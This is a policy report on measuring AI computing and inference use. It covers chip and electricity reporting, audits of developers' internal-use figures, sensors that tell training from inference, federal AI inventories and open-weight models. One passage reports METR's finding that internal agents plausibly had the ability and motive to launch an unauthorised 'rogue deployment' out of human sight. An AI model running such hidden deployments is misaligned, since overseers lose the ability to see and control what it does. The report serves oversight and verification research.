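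The Institute for Progress's figures show how much ownership and use of computing power can differ. It estimates that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has access to only about 10 times as much. The institute attributes the difference to approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that make chips for Chinese buyers, and cloud services. It cites a White House statement that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model through the cloud on Nvidia chips in Thailand. A chip registry might list those chips in Thailand under their owner's name, and an official who relied on it would not count them as computing power used by Moonshot.

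### What electricity use can show

Data-centre operators could also report their electricity use, which they have to measure to pay their bills. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, as adopted in 2023, requires operators to report every year on data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. Five hundred kilowatts can power a few hundred H100s, so the reports should cover much smaller sites than the American cluster threshold would have. The reports include total energy use and the amount used by computing equipment. The directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection, and the public European database gives only aggregated figures.

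Neither Executive Order 14110 nor the 2024 proposal called for electricity figures. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate by the Electric Power Research Institute that data centres used 4 to 5% of American electricity in 2024 and could use 9 to 17% by 2030. Those percentages cover all data centres, including those not used for AI.

Annual electricity use can indicate how heavily chips were used, which capacity can't, because idle chips draw less power than busy ones. OpenAI's fleet had about 1.1 kilowatts of power capacity for each H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. At that ratio, the cluster in the example would use up to about 38,000 megawatt-hours in 29 days. If its owner reported only half as much, an official could infer that many of the chips had been idle or lightly loaded, and lower the estimate of how much AI the cluster could have run.

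Electricity use cannot show how the owner divided computing between training and inference, or between customers and employees. Training and inference both use electricity, and a customer's question takes as much as an employee's if the same model answers both at the same length. A year's total also includes cooling and any ordinary computing on the site. Comparisons over time are unreliable too, because newer chips do more work with the same energy. If a company doubled its inference while replacing its chips with ones that were twice as efficient, its electricity use might not change.

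### The case for counting machines

Hardware is still one of the easiest parts of the AI industry to count. A company can much more easily dispute whether a job is research or product development than whether it has 50,000 chips. Large data centres are also hard to conceal. The Institute for Progress suggests that intelligence agencies look for unreported ones using satellite images, infrared sensors and records from the chip supply chain.

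Regulators would deal with few companies, because a small number of cloud companies and developers own most of the hardware. In September 2024 BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that their reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee. More companies would exceed the same thresholds now, but they would also be large enough to afford the work.

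Counts of machines can also cover users who run downloaded models out of developers' sight, since running many copies takes chips and electricity. Hardware reports could therefore help set an upper limit on inference outside the leading developers.

The companies' trade-secret objection is weaker here than for compute allocation, because outsiders can already estimate several companies' totals. The Defense Production Act would also have protected the 2024 reports. It forbids the government from publishing such information unless the President finds that withholding it would harm national defence. BIS could have used the data, but the public would probably have seen none of it.

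BIS could make a revived quarterly report far more informative by requiring each owner to report how many accelerator-hours its cluster spent on training, its own inference, customers' inference and idle time. BIS already knows how to run such surveys and could check the total against the cluster's maximum. The owner of a rented cluster would need some of the figures from its tenant. BIS would also have to decide how to classify reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, a decision it could put off when counting machines.

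## How reported figures could be checked

A cluster's maximum output limits what the developer that owns it can plausibly report, but can't be used to confirm how the developer divided the cluster's hours between categories. The developer records each job, decides its category and writes the report. It could deliberately understate its internal use, or get the figure wrong because two of its teams categorized similar jobs differently.

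Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to confirm a report on internal use. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could use the written record against them if it later proved false. That argument is stronger for safety claims than for usage figures, because an accident can expose a false claim about safeguards but would not reveal that a company had reported 15% of its inference as internal when the true share was 30%.

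Suppose a developer files this report for one quarter:

| Use | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Training and experiments | 4.0 million |
| Internal inference | 1.5 million |
| Customers' inference | 4.0 million |
| Idle | 0.5 million |

Internal use makes up 1.5 million of the 5.5 million hours of inference, or 27%.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

A penalty for false statements discourages lying but gives a regulator no evidence of whether a figure is true. California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its own framework, but a wrong count of accelerator-hours might not fall under either prohibition. The European Commission can fine a developer that answers a formal request with incorrect or misleading information, which would include a false figure for internal inference.

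Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes penalising knowingly false statements and failure to keep required records, but protecting developers that find and correct their own errors in good faith. Both rules suit a new statistic because companies will make honest mistakes while they learn to classify their computing jobs, and nobody can check an old figure if the company has deleted the logs behind it.

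Penalties deter false reporting only if someone might discover it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, warns that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, California might enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases.

Engineers who run the chips know roughly what the chips are doing, so one of them could discover a false figure. A whistleblower might give a regulator messages showing that managers deliberately chose a misleading category, but would be much less likely to have the correct figure. The whistleblower might also lack legal protection. According to the Institute for Progress, SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that the company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law, so someone who exposed a false usage figure might have to argue that the law required an accurate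 one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but find it unclear how effective they would be, because that depends heavily on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are.

### Reconciling a developer's records

An auditor with access to the company's records could check them against one another. Cloud bills come from another company, so they are good evidence for the total of 10 million hours. The log from the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, typically records when each job ran, how many chips it used and which team started it. The hours in the log should add up to the hours on the bills.

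Sales records provide a check on the hours a developer reports for serving customers. If customers bought 80 trillion tokens, and tests show that one accelerator-hour serves about 20 million tokens, serving them should have taken about 4 million accelerator-hours, which matches the developer's reported figure.

If customers bought only 60 trillion tokens, their purchases would account for 3 million hours. The other million could have gone to free users, to chips held ready for busy periods, or to internal work that the developer recorded as customer use. In the last case, the internal share would be 45% rather than 27%. The auditor could ask a sample of large customers to confirm what they bought, as financial auditors do, and check what a random sample of jobs in the log did.

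The auditor can also confirm that a company treated all its reinforcement learning the same way, but can't call that treatment wrong until a regulator sets a rule. California has no audit requirement, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* concludes that the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

### Examiners who stay

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a permanent federal team to supervise the largest AI developers, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the biggest banks. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to place staff inside the companies, partly to learn about their internal deployments.

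An auditor usually arrives after the quarter has ended, while an examiner on site could watch the developer sort its jobs, ask an engineer about an unusual one, and notice when someone changed a definition. Examiners would still depend on the developer's logs for the totals, because no team could follow millions of jobs individually.

The group expects the volume of examinations to outgrow the government's staff. Under its plan, the government would conduct all examinations at first, and accredited private verifiers could join later if enough capable firms existed. Developers would pay into a fund that the regulator would use to pay the verifiers. The plan would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from any one developer, rotate examination teams and restrict job moves between examiners and the companies they examine. These rules matter for a usage figure because the figure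 depends heavily on judgment, and an examiner who hopes for a job at the company may be slow to question how it classifies its work.

### METR's access to four developers

Competing companies have already let the same outsider, METR, examine their internal use of AI. In May 2026, METR published an assessment of catastrophic risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used the models in-house. METR combined this with six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and incidents that companies had reported to it privately. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's agents.

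METR found that agents did significant engineering work at AI companies. Where progress was easy to verify, they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgment.

It also concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale if the company had actively investigated. An honest developer's report could therefore omit a little unauthorised internal inference, but probably not enough to change the share.

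The assessment was about risk, and METR's summary gives no accelerator-hours or internal share for any of the four companies. The assessment also depended on the companies' consent and on information they supplied. It covered February and March 2026, and OpenAI's use of coding agents has grown many times since then.

METR argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of a single model at release. The same arrangement could be used to measure internal AI use. Four of the largest developers could each show METR their hours in confidence, and METR could publish one combined figure for the share that was internal and had no customer.

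### Telling training from inference

Physical measurements, such as power use, could reduce a checker's dependence on the developer's records. Training adds a backward pass to the calculation used in inference. This pass works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations as that calculation. An update then applies the adjustments. The update depends mainly on memory speed, so the chip's power use briefly drops. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls.

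Researchers have measured these patterns at several points. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power and temperature (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*). Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe to record the work an operator had declared, then flagged anything that looked different (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*). Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single meter for a whole facility (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*).

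| Study | Main result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy in separating training from other work | Nine types of Nvidia chip |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | One H200 chip, 17 AI models |
| Kimpson | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods of training | One H200 chip, one small AI model |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Detected at least 96% of training runs, with 1% false alarms | Simulated data |

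These results are more than accurate enough for a statistic, if the operator is honest and the results carry over to real data centres. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly identified 98.9% of training and mislabelled about 3% of other work as training. If training took 40% of a fleet's time, the classifier's estimate would be about 41.4%.

Checking is harder when an operator has something to hide. The accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's method fell to between 43 and 87% on the most difficult disguised work. Their method also relies on readings from the chip, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) points out that current chips provide little telemetry that an outsider can trust. An external probe avoids that problem but requires physical access. Kimpson's check needs a complete and sound recording of the declared work, and with a bad recording it can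 miss training without any sign of failure. A facility meter detects a regular rhythm, so other computing with a similar rhythm can cause a false alarm.

Network traffic is a less promising way to tell training from inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that both benefit from splitting work among the chips in a server, so traffic between those chips may not show which is running.

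### Why purpose is harder to measure

Neither electricity bills nor any of these methods can separate internal inference from customers' inference, because the two differ in who made the request and why. That information is in account records and contracts.

Even training and inference are hard to tell apart during reinforcement learning, because the model generates answers as part of its training. *APRIL* (2025), a paper on making such training faster, reports that generating these answers takes more than 90% of the running time. Suppose the example developer's 4 million hours of training and experiments include 1 million hours of reinforcement learning. A sensor would probably register about 900,000 of those hours as inference, bringing its inference total to 6.4 million hours instead of the reported 5.5 million. An inspector might then suspect the developer of hiding internal use, when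 it had only counted reinforcement learning as training.

A checker could still estimate internal use by combining the two kinds of evidence. If sensors measured 6.4 million hours of inference and sales records accounted for 4 million, the other 2.4 million would be internal or unpaid use. Internal use would then be at most 38% of the total. This estimate could be a fairly good check if the checker also had a rule for classifying reinforcement learning and a count of free users.

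Compliance is even harder to verify when a rule depends on a job's goal. The Institute for Progress gives the example of an agreement that permits reinforcement learning only when the goal is to make models safer, and says compliance might be impossible to verify even in principle.

### Receipts for computing

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: confirming that declared computing was what the developer said it was, and confirming that no other computing took place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how receipts could do both. Secure hardware would produce a receipt for each workload, and the computing on all the receipts would have to add up to the data centre's capacity. In the paper's example, if the capacity was 10 million hours and the receipts covered only 9 million, an inspector would ask about the rest.

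Some of the hardware for checking reported figures exists. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that can prove which code it ran, so a developer could use one to show that a particular model produced a particular answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) says regulators could require this within two or three years, but finds that the main commercial AI services do not offer it.

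Mathematical proofs require less trust in hardware, but they are slow. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that one such proof takes 803 seconds and proposes a lighter method that would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model. The Institute for Progress suggests rerunning a small sample of jobs to see whether the results match.

All of these can confirm which model ran. A receipt could also include the account that sent the request, but the developer assigns the accounts, so someone would still have to check them against real customers.

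### The proposed verification consortium

The Institute for Progress says none of these technologies is mature. It writes that barely 50 people worldwide, by an optimistic count, work on technical AI verification, and that most of the promising ideas have no working prototype.

Its main remedy is an AI Verification Consortium, which CAISI would lead together with industry. The consortium would decide what it needs to verify and by when, fund research teams and arrange four kinds of practical work:

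- shared testbeds of AI hardware, where researchers could build verification devices and try to break them;
- small prizes for well-defined problems, such as identifying a workload from its power use;
- a larger contest in which teams run real AI work on small clusters, make mock agreements and earn prizes for breaking them undetected or for proving that another team did;
- a pilot data centre designed for verification from the start, which intelligence agencies would help to test.

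The institute would also have DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, build complete prototypes and have the National Science Foundation fund the underlying science.

Of these, the contest would probably help measurement most, because the published tests used only single chips, small groups of chips or simulations. One of its mock agreements could require each team to report what share of its inference is internal, and the other teams would try to check that figure. The institute's own examples are rules that forbid certain work, such as one that allows inference but not training.

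The institute designed the plan mainly for agreements between countries or companies that don't trust each other. It accepts that a government may already be able to enforce rules within its own country without new technology, because it can threaten legal action. A regulator that wants to know the internal share could therefore start with audits and add sensors later.

### Confidentiality and cost

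An auditor could protect the trade secrets in a developer's logs by working on the company's premises and sending the regulator only the corrected totals. The Institute for Progress also suggests using a trusted AI system as an inspector. It would read the sensitive records, give a minimal answer such as whether the company broke the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. The institute cautions that a company might manipulate a simple version of this system.

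Sensors could also reveal how an AI model is built. Gargiulo and Kulp note that earlier researchers recovered the structure of AI models from physical measurements. A facility meter that takes two readings a second, which is all Kimpson and colleagues need, should reveal much less than a probe on each chip. Keeping the raw readings inside the data centre would reduce the risk further. Baker and colleagues would also limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would exempt small users.

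Some monitoring methods slow computing jobs too much to be practical. Rahman and Tajdari report that one detailed way of monitoring chips adds at least 1,200% to a job's running time, whereas the readings they used add no measurable time. The Institute for Progress estimates that an ideal research cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, but $50 million would be about 0.6% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

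Audits mainly require staff time. A regulator could limit the time needed by waiting until a developer had filed all four quarterly reports and then choosing one at random for a full audit. The developer would have to prepare every report as if the regulator would audit it.

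## Government use and independently run open-weight models

An auditor can check a developer's report only against existing records. When an army runs a model on a classified network, or a hospital runs a downloaded one on its own servers, the developer may have no record of the use. Governments publish some information about their AI, but it is mostly counts of projects, and for downloaded models there is often no information to publish.

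### The federal inventory of AI use cases

Every year, US federal agencies must list the ways they use AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the rules. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission. Agencies had to send their lists to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026. An agency that uses no AI must post a notice saying so.

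A typical entry names the use case, the office responsible and any vendor, and gives the use case's stage of development, the problem it addresses, its outputs and its start date. It also describes the data behind the model and indicates whether the use involves personal information. Agencies answer further questions about testing, monitoring and appeals if the use is "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Entries have no fields for the number of users or requests, the cost, or the computing power.

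OMB lets an agency report each of 20 common uses once, even if many offices share it. These uses include drafting documents, summarising reports, transcribing meetings and writing code. Chatbots and coding tools probably produce most of an ordinary agency's language-model traffic, so agencies may report the least detail about their heaviest use.

OMB's latest total, released on 14 April 2026, is 3,611 federal AI use cases for 2025. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, about half. The total also includes uses that agencies are still planning and, for one year, uses they have dropped.

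Even the growth rate is uncertain. Global Government Forum puts it at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%. They differ because the first uses a 2024 total of 1,757 and the second uses about 2,130. The lower total was probably an early count that missed late submissions.

### Why counting use cases does not count use

NASA reported 18 AI use cases in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop, a government technology news site, that the agency's actual use had not changed much. NASA had started to include research and development projects that it previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA in either year, growth in reported use cases across the government falls from 69% to about 51%.

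The count can also stay the same while use grows. If an agency gives a coding tool to 50 programmers one year and 5,000 the next, its inventory lists "generating code using AI" once each year. An OMB official said at a conference that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Such a deployment could add only one line to an agency's inventory, the same as a pilot with ten people.

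Some agencies publish figures that come closer to measuring use. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) estimates the number of licences or users for each common use in bands such as 1–100. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* links to a similar list with estimated licence counts. But the Commission's list has separate rows for transcribing meetings, sorting email and drafting documents, all with Microsoft's Copilot and all in the 1–100 band. Adding up the rows could count the same employee three times, and having a licence doesn't mean that an employee uses the tool.

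OMB could add a field for the number of tokens or requests in the past year. Agencies that buy AI as an online service could often get the number from the vendor. They might still leave the field blank, since Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the risk information that OMB already requires. For common chatbots, OMB might do better to ask the vendors for one total per agency.

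### What defence and intelligence agencies leave out

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to file an inventory. OMB also excludes AI that is part of a national security system in any agency, along with most basic and applied research. Civilian agencies can withhold an entry from the public for the same reasons they can withhold a document under freedom of information law. They may not do so to avoid embarrassment, and if only some details are sensitive, they must publish the rest.

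FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department listed 315 entries in its 2025 AI inventory, 188 of them active, and acknowledged that the inventory was incomplete because it had withheld some information. OMB's guidance doesn't require an agency to publish how many entries it withheld. But if an agency waives a risk-management step for secret use cases, the guidance does require it to publish how many use cases are affected. OMB could apply the same rule to the inventory.

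The Defense Department has a separate, classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, reviewed the list for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). It noted that the department is taking steps to keep track of its AI, although the department has no duty to maintain or publish an inventory. The list has the same limitation as the civilian one, because an "activity" could be a chatbot for the whole department or a small experiment.

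Officials have been more open about GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial chatbots, which offers Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. In September, a senior official said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, and that about 500,000 used generative AI almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). About 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began.

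That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the figure in its headline to a top department official. This conflicts with the lower figure for total users, because the number of people who have ever used a platform cannot be lower than the number who used it in a single week. One official may have had older data, or the larger figure may count accounts or visits. A reporting rule would have to define "user" before anyone could compare the two figures.

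Part of this use will soon be harder to track because the department plans to put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks. A developer might be able to count requests on the unclassified platform, but it may receive no data from a model on an isolated network.

### What Congress requires the Pentagon to track

The annual defence act passed in December 2025 requires the Defense Department to assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. Under the US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a major system must have at least 500 users in the department a year and be part of, or materially affect, an important information system. Systems used only for research or testing do not count.

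Section 1533 therefore sets a numerical threshold for use, whereas California's law relies on the undefined word "extensively". To apply the threshold, officials have to know whether a system has 400 users or 600, but not whether it has 600 or 600,000. The department must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of completing the assessments. Legislators could ask for user numbers then, but the act doesn't require the briefing to include them.

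The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) requires the head of each intelligence agency to track how well its AI performs, including its efficacy, safety and lawfulness. An agency could evaluate every system it owns without counting how often people use them.

The rules for other national security systems are changing. On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum has no equivalent to the framework that came with Biden's, which banned some uses and required extra scrutiny of high-impact ones. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with ideological mandates.

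The new memorandum orders officials to write a policy on governing AI in national security systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. That policy could require each agency to record the AI inference it runs on classified networks. This would be easier to set up while those networks are still being equipped.

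### What contract records add

Public inventories can omit AI that an agency uses. When GAO's auditors were choosing systems to study, one agency's leaders suggested a recent AI project that was not in the public inventory. Contracts can reveal such omissions. They also list vendors and prices, which can show that an agency depends heavily on one company.

The dollar value of a government AI agreement is a poor guide to how much an agency uses a model. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. The $800 million total is a ceiling, so the department could spend far less, and what it spends may go to engineers and prototypes as well as inference. GAO has also found that agreements of this type, which are generally exempt from ordinary federal purchasing rules, risk being less transparent.

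Contract prices can be almost useless as a measure of how much agencies use AI. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced that OpenAI would offer ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Under that offer, an agency with 100,000 daily users would pay the same as one with ten.

Counting contracts would not give an accurate count of the government's AI systems. It would miss AI that arrives without a contract of its own, such as the chatbot that a vendor included, unrequested, in software the General Services Administration bought to track building maintenance. It would also count some systems several times, because one acquisition can involve several contracts. GAO had to review 44 contracts and agreements to study 13 AI acquisitions.

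Records of metered use would be much more informative. When an agency pays by the token or rents chips by the hour, its invoices already show how many tokens or hours it bought. The Defense Department's chief AI officer has said the department lacks computing capacity and must reduce the cost of inference, so its managers have their own reasons to collect these numbers.

### Federal and military exceptions in the frontier laws

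California's SB 53 does not exempt models that the federal government uses, but it limits what developers must report about them. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government." If an agency lawfully uses a model in a cyberattack on a foreign power, the developer doesn't have to include the danger from that operation in its risk assessments. The developer would still have to assess the risk that the model escapes human control, because an escape would not be a government activity even if the agency's work is lawful.

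The exclusion for risks from lawful federal work has little effect on measurement, because a federal agency's use is not the developer's internal use and would not appear in the confidential summaries anyway. The case is less clear if the developer's own engineers run a model for an agency. This looks like internal use, but the developer could leave out of its summary any risks that come from lawful federal work.

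SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. For example, supplying a special version of a model to an intelligence agency is a deployment and could require a public transparency report. If the contract forbids any disclosure of the model's existence, the developer need not publish the report. If the contract forbids only naming the agency, the developer should publish the report without the parts that would identify it.

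A developer can also remove details from its public documents to protect national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore recover those details later, but they would probably not include a usage figure, because the act does not require one.

The EU's AI Act has a broader exemption. Under Article 2(3), it does not apply to AI systems that anyone, whether a ministry or a private contractor, places on the market, puts into service or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army also uses a system for civilian disaster relief, the Act applies to the system for that civilian work. Ordinary policing is not exempt.

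The exemption mentions systems but not general-purpose models. A developer that sells a powerful model to both banks and armies must therefore still file a model report. But the AI Office could have difficulty requesting data on how much inference the armies used. Article 2(3) also protects the member states' authority over national security, and the EU treaties let a government withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

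### Secrecy and the alternatives to publication

Detailed usage figures could reveal secrets. If inference on a top-secret network tripled in a week, an adversary might conclude that an operation was coming. Brookings cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Defense Department used Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, to help with the attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro. A weekly count of Claude's use by military customers might have given warning of the attack. Figures for each model could also show an attacker which supplier was most worth sabotaging.

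These dangers depend on how detailed the figures are and when they are published. An annual total for the whole Defense Department, published after a six-month delay, would show neither a sudden increase nor which unit was responsible. Officials disclosed the number of GenAI.mil users at a public conference, so they evidently consider some totals harmless. The Director of National Intelligence already publishes the total national intelligence budget each year without breaking it down by agency, and a total for inference could follow the same pattern.

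If even a total is too sensitive to publish, officials could give it to legislators in secret. Congress already receives some information on military AI that the public doesn't. According to Lawfare, a section of the same defence act gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including the department's legal analysis. The defence and intelligence committees could ask each agency for its yearly accelerator-hours of inference, with separate figures for classified and unclassified networks. GAO's review of the classified list shows that auditors with clearances can check such records.

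Legislators would then know the amount of government use, but they could calculate its share of all inference only if they also had a total for everyone else. The public would have to trust the legislators. A committee could reduce that problem by publishing a broad range, such as 1–5% of US inference, once it had a usable figure for the US total. Secret totals would also not help people misjudged by an agency's AI, who would learn more from a description of the system than from its accelerator-hours.

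### Downloaded models and missing usage records

A downloaded model does not send its developer a record of its use, so if a law required developers to report their models' total use, they could report accurately only on the copies they run themselves. A developer could include a usage counter in its own software, but users can delete the counter or run the model with other programs.

The EU exempts many open-weight developers from most of the record-keeping described earlier. Under Article 53(2), developers don't have to prepare technical documentation for a model that doesn't pose systemic risk if its licence allows free use, modification and distribution, and they publish its parameters and certain information about it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

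Public statistics are little help in measuring the use of independently run open-weight models. Hugging Face counts downloads, but a single download may lead to one use or a billion. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, counts only its own traffic.

### When a modifier takes on a developer's duties

Many users change a model before they run it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model counts as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate that compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. The new provider's duties are generally limited to the modification, so they would document the new training data and compute but not repeat the original developer's work.

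Consider an open-weight model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and uses 40 billion parameters for each token. Its EU threshold is 10^24 FLOP. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, including the backward pass. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens therefore needs:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP

That is less than 1/40,000 of the threshold, and one H100 running at its theoretical peak speed could do it in a few hours. The last column of the table adds the compute from the original training, because the American state laws count both.

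| Change to the model | Compute for the change | Share of the EU threshold | Original and change, as a share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.002% | 3.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.24% | 3.0% |
| Further training on 1 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 24% | 3.2% |
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 120% | 4.2% |

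Only a company with a large budget would train enough to reach the last row. Most people who modify a model want it to handle legal documents or write in a particular style, which takes far less training. Someone who compresses a model to fit on a laptop may use almost no training compute, but could spread its use more than everyone who fine-tunes it combined.

The EU threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model, so it is higher for larger training runs. Someone modifying a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP can use up to 10^25 FLOP before becoming a provider, while the limit for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP is only 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The rule makes sense as a test of whether the result is a new model, but it can impose duties on the modifier of a weaker model while exempting the modifier of a much stronger one.

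California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning toward the threshold for a frontier model, which is more than 10^26 operations, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25 more. The result is a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 operations itself, so on the most natural reading the model has no frontier developer.

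A stricter reading would attribute the original training to the second company as well. Under that reading, a student who briefly fine-tunes a model someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would also count as a frontier developer. Legislators probably did not intend that, and the student would in any case have only the lighter duties, since the internal-use summaries are required only above $500 million in revenue.

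A modifier that passes either threshold reports on training or risk, as the original developer does, but doesn't have to count anyone's use of the modified model. A lower threshold would bring in thousands of modifiers and produce more documents, but outsiders still wouldn't get a usage figure.

### Chinese models and China's exemption

Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, release many of the most capable open-weight models, and people run them worldwide. When a German manufacturer runs a DeepSeek model on its own servers, neither DeepSeek nor any Chinese or American regulator receives a record of that use. The EU can regulate a developer that placed its model on the EU market, but no EU rule requires the manufacturer to report how many tokens the model produced.

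China's main rules on generative AI would not fill the gap. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The measures therefore do not cover a Chinese developer's internal coding agents, an employees-only chatbot at a Chinese bank, or use abroad.

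The exemption fits the measures' purpose. They largely concern what the public reads and sees, including politically sensitive content, and an internal coding agent's output is not published. Public services that could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Registration gives officials a list of services, but like the American inventory, it would count a chatbot with 100 million users and one with 10,000 as one entry each. China may have other, unpublished ways to collect usage data, particularly from state-owned companies.

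According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, section 1532 of the act bars the US Defense Department from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and certain other companies and countries. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers case by case, such as for research or counterterrorism.

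Enforcing the ban may require the kind of record needed to measure open-weight use. A copy of a DeepSeek model on an isolated military computer sends no traffic to China, so officials can't find it by monitoring the network. They would need a list of the models installed on the department's own machines, and they could add to it the hours each model ran.

### What cloud hosts could report

Cloud companies know a good deal about some open-weight use. What they know depends on what they sell.

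| What the customer buys | What the cloud company can count | What it usually can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a named model, priced by the token | Tokens for each model | What the customer does with the answers |
| A named model on reserved machines | Accelerator-hours for each model | How much of the time the customer needs the machines |
| Bare machines | Accelerator-hours | Which model runs, or whether any does |

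The first row is market use, but a regulator would still need that figure for the denominator. Hosts could supply it from their billing records. Most independent use falls in the other two rows.

A cloud company could help officials calculate an upper limit on independent open-weight inference on bare machines. Suppose it rents out 10 million accelerator-hours in a quarter. Developers of closed models account for 7 million and report their own use, and customers of named models on reserved machines account for another 1 million. That leaves at most 2 million hours for independent open-weight inference. The actual figure could be much lower, since the remaining customers may be training models, forecasting the weather or rendering films.

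The cloud company could narrow the range by asking a random sample of those customers what they ran. Monitoring each job would give a more reliable answer, but it would let the company inspect work that customers rented whole machines to keep private.

### Machines that nobody counts

Many copies of open-weight models run on their users' own machines, in university clusters, company server rooms and homes, so cloud companies have no billing records for them.

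Home use may matter less than the number of people involved suggests. Suppose a million people each run an open-weight model on a laptop for two hours a day at 20 tokens a second:

1,000,000 × 7,200 × 20 = 144 billion tokens a day

The cluster of about 50,500 H100s in the earlier example could produce roughly 2 to 9 trillion tokens a day. The million laptops together would produce about 2 to 7% of that, running smaller models that need less arithmetic per token. Measuring use in every home would therefore be very intrusive and would count only a small part of the total.

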